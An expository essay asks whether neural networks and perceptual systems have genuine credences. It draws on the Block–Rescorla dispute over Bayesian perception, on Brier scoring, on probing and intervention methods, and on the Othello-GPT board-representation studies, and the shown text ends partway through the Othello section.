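# Whether neural networks have genuine credences and other states that can be accurate or inaccurate

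## What a credence is, and what would show that a network has one

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by estimating which word is likely to come next. Researchers who test them often want to know how confident a model is in its answers, as well as how many it gets right. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the simplest method. A researcher asks a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the model answers "75%", and the researcher concludes that the model has a credence of 0.75 in that claim.

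It is unclear what the 75% reflects. The program that writes the reply picks each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the figure might be little more than a result of chance. It might come from a way of hedging that is common in the model's training text. Or the network might contain a state that varies with how likely it is that Fincher directed the film, and that state might have caused the reply. In that case, the network would contain something that could be more or less accurate about Fincher, as a person's confidence can be.

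Keeling and Street think that researchers usually mean reports of a model's confidence literally. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, and a model can be honest about its confidence only if it has some. Percentages that match the facts on average would not make a model honest in this sense, since it could produce them by imitating a person whose percentages match the facts. Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

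### Propositions, beliefs and credences

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be true. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude because it is one of several attitudes, including doubt, hope and fear, that someone can have towards the same proposition. These are the standard definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006).

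Outright belief of this kind is all or nothing, whereas confidence comes in degrees. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, gives the example of someone who believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, with a credence of about 0.9999, and that they will go to the gym later today, with a credence of about 0.8. Philosophers disagree about whether outright belief is just high credence. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as open, yet believe outright, with less confidence, that their son is at school. We can ask whether a network has credences without settling that dispute.

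Traditionally, the exact number for a credence comes from the bets a person would accept. If you would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.8. This works as a rough measure but fails as a definition, because someone can have opinions without any interest in betting on them. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek illustrate this with an imaginary Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but is indifferent among all outcomes, so no bet could reveal that confidence. Jackson reports that many philosophers have since moved away from betting definitions and now treat credences as mental states of real people, often vague and sometimes irrational.

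Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models must mean the term in this mental sense. If credences were only a summary of choices, the right evidence for them would be a consistent pattern of choices, and it would be odd to ask a model for a percentage.

Beliefs and credences are among what philosophers call intentional states, meaning states that are about something. Everyday intentions are another example. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), Rescorla characterizes these states by the conditions the world must meet for them to succeed. A belief that Napoleon was born in Corsica is true if he was born there and false otherwise. A perception of an object as a green cube is accurate only if the object is green and a cube. An intention to eat lentils for lunch is fulfilled if the person does so and thwarted otherwise. Rescorla calls these truth, accuracy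 and fulfilment conditions veridicality conditions.

Many things carry evidence about the world without being accurate or inaccurate. The warmth of a stone left in the sun is evidence of sunshine, but if a stove warmed the stone instead, its warmth would not be an inaccurate representation of the weather.

### Two senses in which a credence can be accurate

Credences fit this scheme less well than beliefs do. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The proposition is true if he directed the film, but the degree, 0.75, has no truth condition. If the proposition is true, though, a credence of 0.75 is closer to the truth than 0.6 and further from it than 0.9.

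The most common way to measure the distance is the Brier score. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the actual credence and the ideal. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts a minus sign in front of the same formula, so higher scores are better.) The penalties for a single proposition are as follows.

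| Credence | If the proposition is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| 0.9 | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 |

Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the penalty by 0.08 if the proposition is true and raises it by 0.32 if it is false. Someone whose credence is 0.7 therefore expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from staying at 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 from exaggerating to 0.9. Every other figure also has a higher expected penalty than 0.7. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper".

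The Brier score measures only how close a number is to the truth. A person who gives 0.5 to heads on a fair coin scores 0.25 however the coin lands, even though 0.5 is a reasonable credence. A good score also doesn't show that a number is anybody's credence, because a researcher can compute a Brier score for any list of numbers between 0 and 1 paired with any list of claims. The score measures the accuracy of a state inside a network only if the network has a state that is about the claim, and showing that it does requires separate evidence.

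### Credences, chances and curves

A credence of 0.7 in rain is different from a belief that the chance of rain is 0.7, though the two are easy to confuse. If the chance really is 0.7 and the day stays dry, the belief is true, but the credence incurs a squared-error penalty of 0.49. Chances are features of the world, while credences are features of whoever has them, so the two can differ. Rescorla gives the example of someone who mistakes a biased coin with a 0.3 chance of landing heads for a fair one, and so has a credence of 0.5 in heads.

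Past events make the difference between a credence and a belief about chance clearer. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) discusses Amy, who is 0.5 confident that her package came. Amy knows that the chance it came is now either 0 or 1, since it either came or did not, so her credence cannot be a belief that the chance is 0.5.

Lennertz nevertheless defends a related but subtler view, on which every credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. In the standard objection, a reliable mathematician tells Amy that the package came if and only if some difficult mathematical statement is true. Amy now has conclusive evidence about whether the package came, but she cannot tell whether it is evidence for or against. She may reasonably be 0.5 confident that the package came, though she knows that the evidence supports a credence of either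 0 or 1. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a middling probability as a basis for action without believing it. This remains a minority position. If credences were thoughts about evidence or probability, an animal or a network with no grasp of either could not have any, and Jackson notes that the need to explain how unsophisticated creatures can have credences is one reason to resist such reductions.

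Language models write so much about probabilities that it is easy to mistake their statements about chances for credences. A model that completes "The forecast puts the chance of rain at" with "70%" has produced a sentence about a chance, which doesn't show how confident the model is that it will rain, or whether it has credences at all.

The mathematics that scientists use to describe credences can mislead in a similar way. People who walk or steer towards a remembered spot without landmarks tend to overshoot it. One successful model explains this by a prior (the credences a system has before it takes in the evidence) that favours slow speeds. The navigation system underestimates the person's speed and therefore the distance covered. Scientists write the prior as a curve over numbers, where the area under the curve between two speeds gives the credence that the true speed lies between them.

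But speeds are not numbers, and the curve that describes a prior over speeds depends on the unit. Ten metres per second is 32.8084 feet per second, so the curve in feet has to be about 3.28 times as wide as the curve in metres, and correspondingly lower. The area under the metres curve from 0 to 10 equals the area under the feet curve from 0 to 32.8084, and both curves describe the same prior. A single curve could also describe a prior over speeds, sizes or distances, since its shape doesn't determine which. Rescorla concludes that the credal state, meaning the assignment of credences to hypotheses about speed, is psychologically real and the curve is not.

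The same caution applies even more strongly to the insides of a neural network, because they consist of numbers. A list of positive numbers that add up to 1 looks like a set of credences, and every language model computes such a list for each word it writes.

### How a language model arrives at "75%"

The model's software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through the stack of layers that makes up a transformer, the model's design. Within each layer, an attention mechanism mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention allows the vector for "it" to reflect that "it" refers to the class. Each layer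 adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, which feeds the next layer. The network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer and position for a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the model answers.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into token probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and only the tokens "True" and "False" have any real chance of coming next. If the logit for "True" is 1.1 higher than the logit for "False", the probabilities are about 0.75 and 0.25. Users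 can also choose a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the same logits give "True" a probability of 0.90, and at a temperature of 2 they give it 0.63.

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token. The "75%" in the Fincher example is therefore one of several answers the software could have drawn, and the figure is not itself a token probability. The token "75" might have had a probability of only 0.2, with "80" and "90" only slightly less likely. Token probabilities are mainly about what comes next in a text. They add up to 1 because softmax makes them do so, whatever the network has learned about films. Keeling and Street doubt that researchers yet know how to derive credences in propositions from them.

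Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm works through a body of text, often trillions of words long, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of responses, to favour those that are helpful, honest and harmless. A chatbot's stated confidence of 75% therefore depends partly on how people write about confidence and partly on the kind of reply that human raters preferred.

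Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict words can do nothing but predict words. The inference leaves out post-training, and it treats the training objective as a complete account of what the network does. Predicting text about the world might be easier for a network with internal states that track the world. We can only determine whether a given network has such states by examining it after training.

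### Probes and interventions

Researchers rely mainly on two techniques in such examinations, and Millière and Buckner explain both with an example of subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent writer continues with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The question is whether a language model that gets this right has an internal state that represents the subject as plural.

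A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, researchers can collect activations for many sentences with subjects known to be singular or plural, train the probe to tell the two apart, and test it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about grammatical number, but the network may not use that information.

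An intervention is a change to the activations, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, researchers can erase the information about grammatical number and leave the rest alone. If the model's verbs then stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was relying on that information. Karim Lasri and colleagues found this in experiments in 2022.

Researchers can also combine the two techniques to trace a mistake to an internal state. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" from the activations at that moment. If the researchers push the activations towards "singular" and the model then writes the correct verb, they have some evidence that a wrong internal state caused the wrong word. This evidence depends on a prior judgement that the state is supposed to register whether the subject is singular or plural. Neither technique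 provides that judgement, and philosophers have competing theories of where it comes from.

### Realism, instrumentalism and interpretationism

Suppose a scientist predicts a system's behaviour well by ascribing credences to it. Three views of this success recur in the literature.

If a scientist's model successfully treats a system as having credences, a realist takes that as good reason to think that the system has internal states at least roughly like those credences, and that these states cause its behavior.

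Instrumentalists treat the attribution of credences to a network as a tool for predicting its behavior. They hold that the network behaves as if it had credences, but that successful predictions give no reason to believe it has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models, a result that an instrumentalist can fully accept.

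Interpretationists reject the choice between real belief and useful fiction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system believes something if an observer can capture a pattern in its behaviour simply and fairly accurately by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Nothing more is required of its internal states. On this view, a sufficiently good chess computer would have beliefs about its opponent's rook.

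### Five questions to put to each case

These views call for different evidence, and so do the systems people have ascribed credences to, which range from pea plants to chatbots. But we can ask the same five questions about every system. These questions overlap with four conditions for belief in language models that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024: accuracy, coherence, use, and uniformity, which requires that one method of reading the state work across different topics.

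One question is what the system's states carry information about. If an activation pattern rises and falls with the confidence a model states, such as "75%", it might track whether Fincher directed the film, how often his name appears beside the title, or merely whether the sentence is the sort people write. Even a state that tracked the truth might not be a credence. Keeling and Street observe that a probe could predict which claims are true from a model's desires, if those desires happened to match the facts. They add that a state might represent a claim as true without representing any degree of confidence in it.

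On a realist view, the system must use the information the state carries, so the state must affect what the system does in a way that makes sense given what the state is about. If an intervention lowers a model's supposed confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the model should hedge more or name another director. If it produces gibberish, that shows only that the intervention broke something.

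To count as a credence, a state must be capable of error. Millière and Buckner use the old example of a frog with a neural state that flies trigger and bees sometimes trigger too. If the state is about whatever triggers it, then it is about flies-or-bees and is never wrong. Most theories avoid this result by appealing to the state's function, meaning what evolution or learning selected it to respond to. A credence needs both a proposition that could be false and a degree that could be too high or too low.

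The standard for how the state should change with evidence is the posterior, the credence that an ideal reasoner would have after taking the evidence into account. Suppose the prior credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, and the prompt now includes a magazine article that names him as the director. If such an article is four times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 12 to 1 and the posterior is about 0.92. A network's figure might move by the right amount, or in the right direction by the wrong amount. It might also respond just as strongly to a passage that mentions Fincher but has no bearing on who directed the film.

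One test is whether the network's states fit together as probabilities should. Coherent credences assign 1 to anything certain to be true, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The credences in a proposition and its negation must therefore add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to the proposition that Fincher directed the film and 0.5 to its negation. Its total Brier penalty is 0.34 if he did and 0.74 if he did not. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalties would be 0.32 and 0.72, so the incoherent pair is less accurate whether or not he directed the film. A theorem generalizes this result to any continuous, strictly proper score, showing that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whichever propositions are true.

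A network need not be perfectly coherent to have credences, since people are not perfectly coherent and most philosophers still think they have credences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni (2025) suggesting that language models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability. Human subjects break the same axioms when psychologists ask them for explicit probabilities. Rescorla does not count this against the view that human perception uses credences, because a system can be bad at stating probabilities and still compute with them. A realist about network credences can make the same argument, but only if there is separate evidence that coherent states underlie the incoherent reports.

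## The dispute over pea plants and human perception

Research on human perception provides the best-developed case that people have credences they cannot state. Many cognitive scientists explain perceptual errors with Bayesian models, in which the perceptual system combines a prior with sensory evidence to reach a posterior. The philosopher Ned Block doubts that such models describe what happens inside the system, partly because of an experiment on pea plants.

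### Roots in two pots

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, split the roots of each plant between two pots with the same average concentration of nutrients. The concentration stayed constant in one pot and varied in the other. When the average was 0.15 grams per litre or more, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot. When it was below 0.01 grams per litre, they grew more in the variable pot.

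Risk sensitivity theory, which biologists use to predict how animals should respond to variable resources, predicts this switch. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016) illustrates the reasoning with a stranded traveller who needs $900 to get home and can either take a guaranteed $800 or toss a coin for $1,000. The toss is worth only $500 on average, but only the toss can win enough to get home. Similarly, a plant whose average supply is too low to live on does better with a variable supply, which might provide enough, while a well-supplied plant does better with a constant one.

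Nobody yet knows how the plants do it. Dener and her colleagues caution that some of the effect may be a by-product of how growth responds to nitrogen. To see how, suppose a root grows 0, 1 or 4 millimetres a day at nutrient levels of 0, 1 or 2. A constant level of 1 produces 1 millimetre a day, while alternating between 0 and 2 averages 2 millimetres. Now suppose that growth flattens out in rich soil, so that levels of 8, 9 and 10 produce 20, 23 and 24 millimetres. A constant level of 9 produces 23 millimetres, while alternating between 8 and 10 averages 22. The root would grow more in the variable pot when soil is poor and more in the constant pot when soil is rich, even though nothing in it registers how much the supply varies.

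### Simulating Bayesian inference

Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, uses pea plants as a warning to psychologists. A pea plant behaves as if it represented both the average nutrient level and the uncertainty about it. But it has no nervous system, and no one has found anything in it that could be called a representation of uncertainty. Block concludes that plants only behave as if they were "monitoring" uncertainty, and that we should interpret similar claims about human vision the same way until we have better evidence.

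Block relies on a distinction between implementing Bayesian inference and simulating it. A system implements it if it has internal states that serve as the prior and the posterior, and the prior state helps cause the posterior state. A system simulates it if it arrives at much the same outputs in some other way. Block borrows an example from the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey, in which someone looks for lost keys in the place where they find it easiest to picture them, then in the next easiest place, and so on. If places where the keys have often turned up are easier to picture, the search will follow the probabilities, even though the searcher never considers how likely any place is.

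In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla defends the realist view by analogy with physics. He argues that the success of Bayesian models gives us reason to believe in the credences they posit, just as the success of particle physics gives us reason to believe in subatomic particles. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) replies that the analogy fails because natural selection favours behaviour that fits Bayesian norms, whatever mechanism produces it. We should therefore expect organisms to behave roughly as these models predict even if the organisms have no credences.

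Rescorla replies that there is also no reason for evolution to favor simulation over implementation. This seems right, but it only makes selection neutral between the two. A weaker version of Block's point still holds. Selection would tend to produce good performance under uncertainty either way, so such performance is poor evidence of credences, and a realist needs more specific evidence.

### Why the plants are a poor comparison

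Rescorla agrees with Block that pea plants have no credences, and thinks nothing in the experiment suggested otherwise. The experimenters set how often each nutrient level occurred in the pots, and root growth responds to these objective frequencies. An engineer could build a machine whose output depends on how often a biased coin lands heads, and the machine would not need a degree of confidence about the coin.

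It is also too easy to describe things in Bayesian terms. Rescorla adapts an example from Daniel Dennett, in which a lectern stays where it is because it wants to be in the best place in the universe and is confident that it is already there. The description fits everything the lectern does, but inertia explains the same behaviour, and attributing a credence to the lectern adds nothing. Interpretationists also need a reason to exclude the lectern. The mechanism behind the plants' behaviour, unlike the lectern's, is still unknown, but nobody has proposed a Bayesian model of root growth, with a definite prior, that could be tested against measurements.

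Scientists do have such a model for human navigation. In it, a prior that favours slow speeds explains why people who steer towards a remembered spot tend to overshoot it. In the simplest version, the system averages the speed its senses indicate with the speed the prior favours, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance, a measure of spread. Suppose the prior centres on zero, the person moves at 2 metres per second and the target is 10 metres away. If the visual signal is clear, with a ninth of the prior's variance, it gets nine tenths of the weight, so the person's estimated speed is 1.8 metres per second and they stop after 11.1 metres. If the signal is degraded, with a third of the prior's variance, the estimate falls to 1.5 metres per second and they stop after 13.3 metres.

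People do overshoot more when the experimenters degrade the visual signal. An alternative model, in which the brain's running total of distance leaks away over time, also explains overshooting but predicts that the quality of the signal makes no difference. The Bayesian model also explains why people undershoot targets that are relatively far away. Rescorla thinks belief in the prior is justified because the model both makes precise predictions and gives a single explanation for several effects. He grants that perception might only simulate Bayesian inference, but thinks this suggestion deserves attention only once someone develops it into a model that explains as much.

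This reply shows that the plants are not a parallel case. It doesn't rule out a simpler mechanism in the brain that produces the same pattern of errors, because the leaky total is only one of many possible alternatives.

### The argument from altered priors

Rescorla also argues from what happens when circumstances change. In a virtual-reality experiment by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer (2011), people travelled along a straight path and then tried to reproduce the distance. The distances in each session came from a short, medium or long range. People's estimates drifted towards the session's average, so they overshot the shorter distances and undershot the longer ones.

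A realist can explain the drift by saying that the system has a prior over distances and revises it after each trial. Suppose the prior has come to centre on the session's average and is as wide as the sensory noise. In a session that averages 8 metres, a path sensed as 12 metres produces an estimate of 10. In a session that averages 16, the same path produces an estimate of 14.

Instrumentalists can describe this shift, but Rescorla argues that they have no principled explanation for it. If a system merely behaves as if it had a certain prior, that gives us no reason to expect its behaviour to change as though the prior had been revised. Learning from reward could retrain the system, but these participants received feedback only in a few practice trials at the start. Rescorla's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could still undermine it.

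Other experiments support the same conclusion. People normally interpret shading as if light came from above. After people in these experiments saw scenes lit from another direction, their judgements of shape changed, and so did their judgements of lightness in a separate task. The change in the lightness task is particularly useful evidence, because retraining a stored response to each image in the shape task would not have caused it. A single state about the direction of light, used in both tasks, explains both changes.

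### What Block's answer costs

Block finds the argument unconvincing. He replies that a mechanism that can mimic a prior may also be able to mimic a revised prior. He considers the case for realism weak until someone compares the candidate mechanisms. But Block has not yet explained how a mechanism would mimic a revised prior, and Rescorla is entitled to ask for that explanation.

One candidate comes from Thurley (2016), in *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*. Thurley's model concerns people who reproduce intervals of time, but it applies equally to distances. The system measures the current stimulus and mixes the result with a reference carried over from earlier trials. The mixture becomes the new reference, and the system keeps reproducing the stimulus until it reaches that value:

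new reference = *a* × current measurement + (1 − *a*) × old reference

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.7 and the paths in the session average 8 metres, people will on average reproduce a 12-metre path as 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.8 metres. If the paths average 16 metres, they will reproduce it as 13.2 metres. The estimates move towards the session's average without any reward, and no part of the system holds a distribution over distances.

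Block could use this model to provide the explanation he promised, but he would have to accept that the system has an internal state that plays much of the role of a prior. The reference carries information about the distances typical of the session, helps to cause the response, and changes with evidence. It is out of date for a while after the experimenter switches to a new range. A realist could reasonably call it the centre of a prior. Thurley in fact offers the model as a step towards explaining how the brain carries out the strategy that Bayesian models describe. An instrumentalist who adopts the model can still deny that the system represents how widely the distances vary.

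Thurley calculates that, if measurement and reproduction run at the same rate, errors are smallest when the weight *a* equals 1 minus the average variance of the measurement noise divided by the variance of the stimuli. With a noise variance of 6, the best weight is 0.7 if the distances have a variance of 20, and 0.5 if they have a variance of 12. A system with its weight fixed at one of these values would do worse in a session where the other was best. A system that adjusted its weight correctly would have to be sensitive to both variances, and the instrumentalist would also have to explain that sensitivity.

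Words also affect the estimates. In *Combining Symbolic Cues with Sensory Input and Prior Experience*, researchers showed people the word "short" or "long" as a cue to the distance, and people combined the cue with their experience of earlier trials. A single running average can't take the cue into account. The model could keep a separate reference for each word, but each such addition makes it look less like a simple alternative to a prior.

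The realist's explanation also has problems. *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* reports a new analysis of Petzschner and Glasauer's data. Their model captured the drift towards the average, but not how strongly each response depended on the previous trial. Thurley's model does produce effects of this kind, but it might not fit these data. The new analysis supports a different account, in which people differ in how much continuity they expect from one trial to the next. This account revises the realist's explanation but still relies on expectations.

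A drift without feedback can also arise outside perception. In *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation*, people judged the direction in which they were moving. When the researchers changed only the range of available responses, the estimates expanded or contracted to match. The researchers attribute most of the bias to how people map their perceptions onto the available responses. This explanation seems less natural when people respond by travelling a distance again, but it means that a shift in responses does not necessarily reflect a shift in a prior.

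Block's answer therefore works for the drift in distance estimates, which a plausible mechanism could produce without a full distribution. It is less convincing for the transfer between shape and lightness, because a running average of past distances does not explain that transfer. The evidence for stored expectations is stronger than the evidence that they include a credence for every range of distances.

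### How neurons could carry a distribution

If perception does use such credences, neurons must encode them. They cannot encode each one separately, because there are infinitely many ranges of speed or distance. Rescorla describes two main proposals for how neurons might encode them.

In a parametric code, neural activity fixes a few numbers that determine the whole distribution. Suppose three groups of neurons respond most strongly to speeds of 8, 10 and 12 metres per second, and in a brief interval they fire 2, 6 and 2 times. On one scheme, the mean of the distribution is the average of the preferred speeds, weighted by the number of spikes: (2 × 8 + 6 × 10 + 2 × 12) / 10 = 10. The variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes, say 20 divided by that total, which here gives 2. In dim light the groups might fire only 1, 3 and 1 times, which leaves the mean at 10 but doubles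 the variance to 4. If the distribution is a bell curve, the credence that the speed exceeds 12 rises from about 0.08 to 0.16, although no single neuron encodes either number.

In a sampling code, activity fluctuates at random and each momentary value stands for one possibility. The voltage across a neuron's membrane might stand for a speed of 9 metres per second at one moment and 11 at the next. The credence in a range of speeds is the chance that the voltage will stand for a speed in that range. Suppose ten successive voltages stand for 9, 10, 13, 10, 8, 11, 14, 10, 9 and 10 metres per second. Two of the ten speeds exceed 12, so a process that relied on these samples would treat the credence in a speed above 12 as about 0.2. If the underlying chance is 0.16, a longer series would usually give a closer estimate.

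Both proposals are biologically plausible, but neither is well confirmed. Rescorla and Block also disagree about what a credence has to be. Rescorla regards a tendency to produce samples as one way of having credences. In a proposal by Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater, the brain draws samples but never calculates with probabilities. Block cites this proposal as an example of how a system could simulate the effect of a prior. Rescorla and Block could agree on every detail of such a mechanism and still disagree about whether it contains credences.

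Parametric codes raise a similar problem. A mean and a variance determine a bell curve only if the distribution is a bell curve, and *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* points out that a visual system built to suit bell curves need not represent that fact. Block asks why the system could not also act as if it represented the mean and variance without representing them. One answer is that the shape of the curve is built in and stays the same, while the mean and variance change from one glance to the next. If later processing responds correctly to those changes, some physical state must carry the information about them.

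Measurements of the human brain somewhat support this answer. In 2015 Ruben van Bergen and colleagues scanned the visual cortex of participants who viewed tilted gratings and rotated a bar to match. From each scan they estimated the tilt and how much uncertainty the cortical activity left about it. When this uncertainty was high, participants' matches varied more and their usual bias away from horizontal and vertical was stronger. So the visual system seemed to rely more on its biases when its evidence was poor, as Bayesian inference requires.

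Block replies that neurons tuned to different tilts compete, and that "degree of cortical competition" describes the measurements just as well as "uncertainty" does. He accepts that the degree of competition could count as an implicit representation of uncertainty, and denies only that the visual system represents uncertainty explicitly. But a realist about credences doesn't need an explicit representation. If strong competition reliably accompanies poor evidence and makes the system rely less on that evidence, it does what a low degree of confidence is supposed to do.

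In a related proposal, the philosopher Steven Gross suggests that a visual state might represent that something is red, with a probability of 0.7 belonging to the attitude rather than to what the state represents. Credences are usually thought to have this structure. Block suspects that this sort of probability is only implicit, and so compatible with instrumentalism. If he is right, his instrumentalism rules out less than it appears to. Rahnev, Block and colleagues (2021), a group of two proponents and two sceptics, found substantial disagreement about what the idea that perception is probabilistic means and how to test it.

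### Networks that learn to handle uncertainty

Artificial networks can easily come to behave in Bayesian-looking ways. Rescorla himself cites work by Thomas Weisswange and colleagues (2011) in which systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's responses according to the rewards they earn, came to mimic some kinds of Bayesian inference. Block is therefore right that rewards for good responses can produce such behaviour even if nobody builds in a prior. Rescorla replies that the participants in the distance experiment had no rewards to learn from. This answers the suggestion that rewards during the session caused the drift, but leaves open whether earlier learning or evolution had already equipped people with a mechanism, such as a running average, that adapts without further reward.

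Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma (2017) trained generic neural networks on feedback that contained no probabilities, yet the networks learned to take uncertainty into account. The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose a network must locate an object from a sight and a sound, and its training penalises the square of its error. The sight indicates position 10 and the sound position 14. If the sight has a variance of 1 and the sound a variance of 3, the guess with the lowest expected penalty is 11. If the variances are swapped, it is 13. The network can therefore keep its errors low only by responding to signs of how reliable each cue is, even though its training feedback doesn't include that information.

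This result supports both sides. It supports Block's view that pressure towards good performance is enough to produce Bayesian-looking behaviour, without a designer specifying how the system represents uncertainty. But if a network with fixed weights shifts its guess from 11 to 13 when the reliabilities swap, its activations must differ between the two cases. Those activations carry information about reliability, and the network uses it. Whether they amount to credences depends on how they work, for example on whether one state guides several judgements, as the assumed direction of light seems to in human vision. Researchers can investigate this far more easily in an artificial network than in a brain, because they can record and change every activation. They can also test whether the argument from altered priors applies to networks that adapt to new material while their weights stay fixed.

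### Explanation without mechanism, and uncertainty without Bayes

Block and Rescorla tend to connect realism with claims about mechanism. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that these are separate questions. A mechanistic model describes the process that connects a system's inputs to its outputs, while a black-box model only relates the inputs to the outputs. Williams and Drayson reject the common philosophical assumption that black-box models must be instrumentalist. They argue that realism concerns whether a model truly explains something, and that explanations need not describe mechanisms. For instance, some cicadas have life cycles that last a prime number of years, and biologists explain this by the advantage of rarely coinciding with the cycles of other species.

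The pea plants fit this view well. Risk sensitivity theory might correctly explain why natural selection favoured plants that switch between the two pots, even though no plant has a credence about nutrients. But this kind of realism is too weak to establish the sort of credences that Block and Rescorla disagree about. A black-box model of human vision could correctly explain why we see as we do without showing whether any of our internal states is a degree of confidence.

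Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, object to realism on different grounds. They accept that minds must cope with uncertainty, but deny that this means minds use probabilities. Mathematicians have developed several other ways to represent uncertainty. With imprecise probabilities, for example, a system's confidence in rain could be a range from 0.6 to 0.8 rather than a single number. Colombo and colleagues argue that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals, and that the evidence does not clearly favour it. They suspect that scientists often choose it because statistics and machine learning offer many ready-made Bayesian tools. They recommend agnosticism about whether Bayesian models are true.

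Rescorla would presumably ask, as he asks Block, for a rival model that explains the overshooting and the drift equally well. That is a fair demand of anyone who claims that a particular rival is true, but it has less force against agnostics, who can point out that scientists have put far less work into the alternatives. Their objection also leaves part of the realist's position intact, because a range from 0.6 to 0.8 is still a state about rain and can still be too high or too low. The objection casts doubt on whether such states take exact values that add up as the rules of probability require.

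## A network trained on Othello moves

A credence in rain can be too high or too low only because it is about rain. Philosophers disagree about what makes a physical state about one thing rather than another, a question that arises before we consider probabilities. The best-studied test case among neural networks is a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of discs all over the board, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

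In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", and the network learned to predict the next square. The training data didn't describe the board, the colours or the rules. The squares were 60 different tokens, with no indication that C4 is next to B4.

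After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain the low error rate. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves, and when Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that opened with C5, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square from the network's activations as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same probes got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network.

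Even an accurate probe might mislead. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes a possible case in which the activations store only the list of moves, and the probe learns the rules of Othello during its own training and uses them to work out the board. The network would then contain no state that represents the colour of a square.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59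 to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had done badly. They trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" is the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached 75%.

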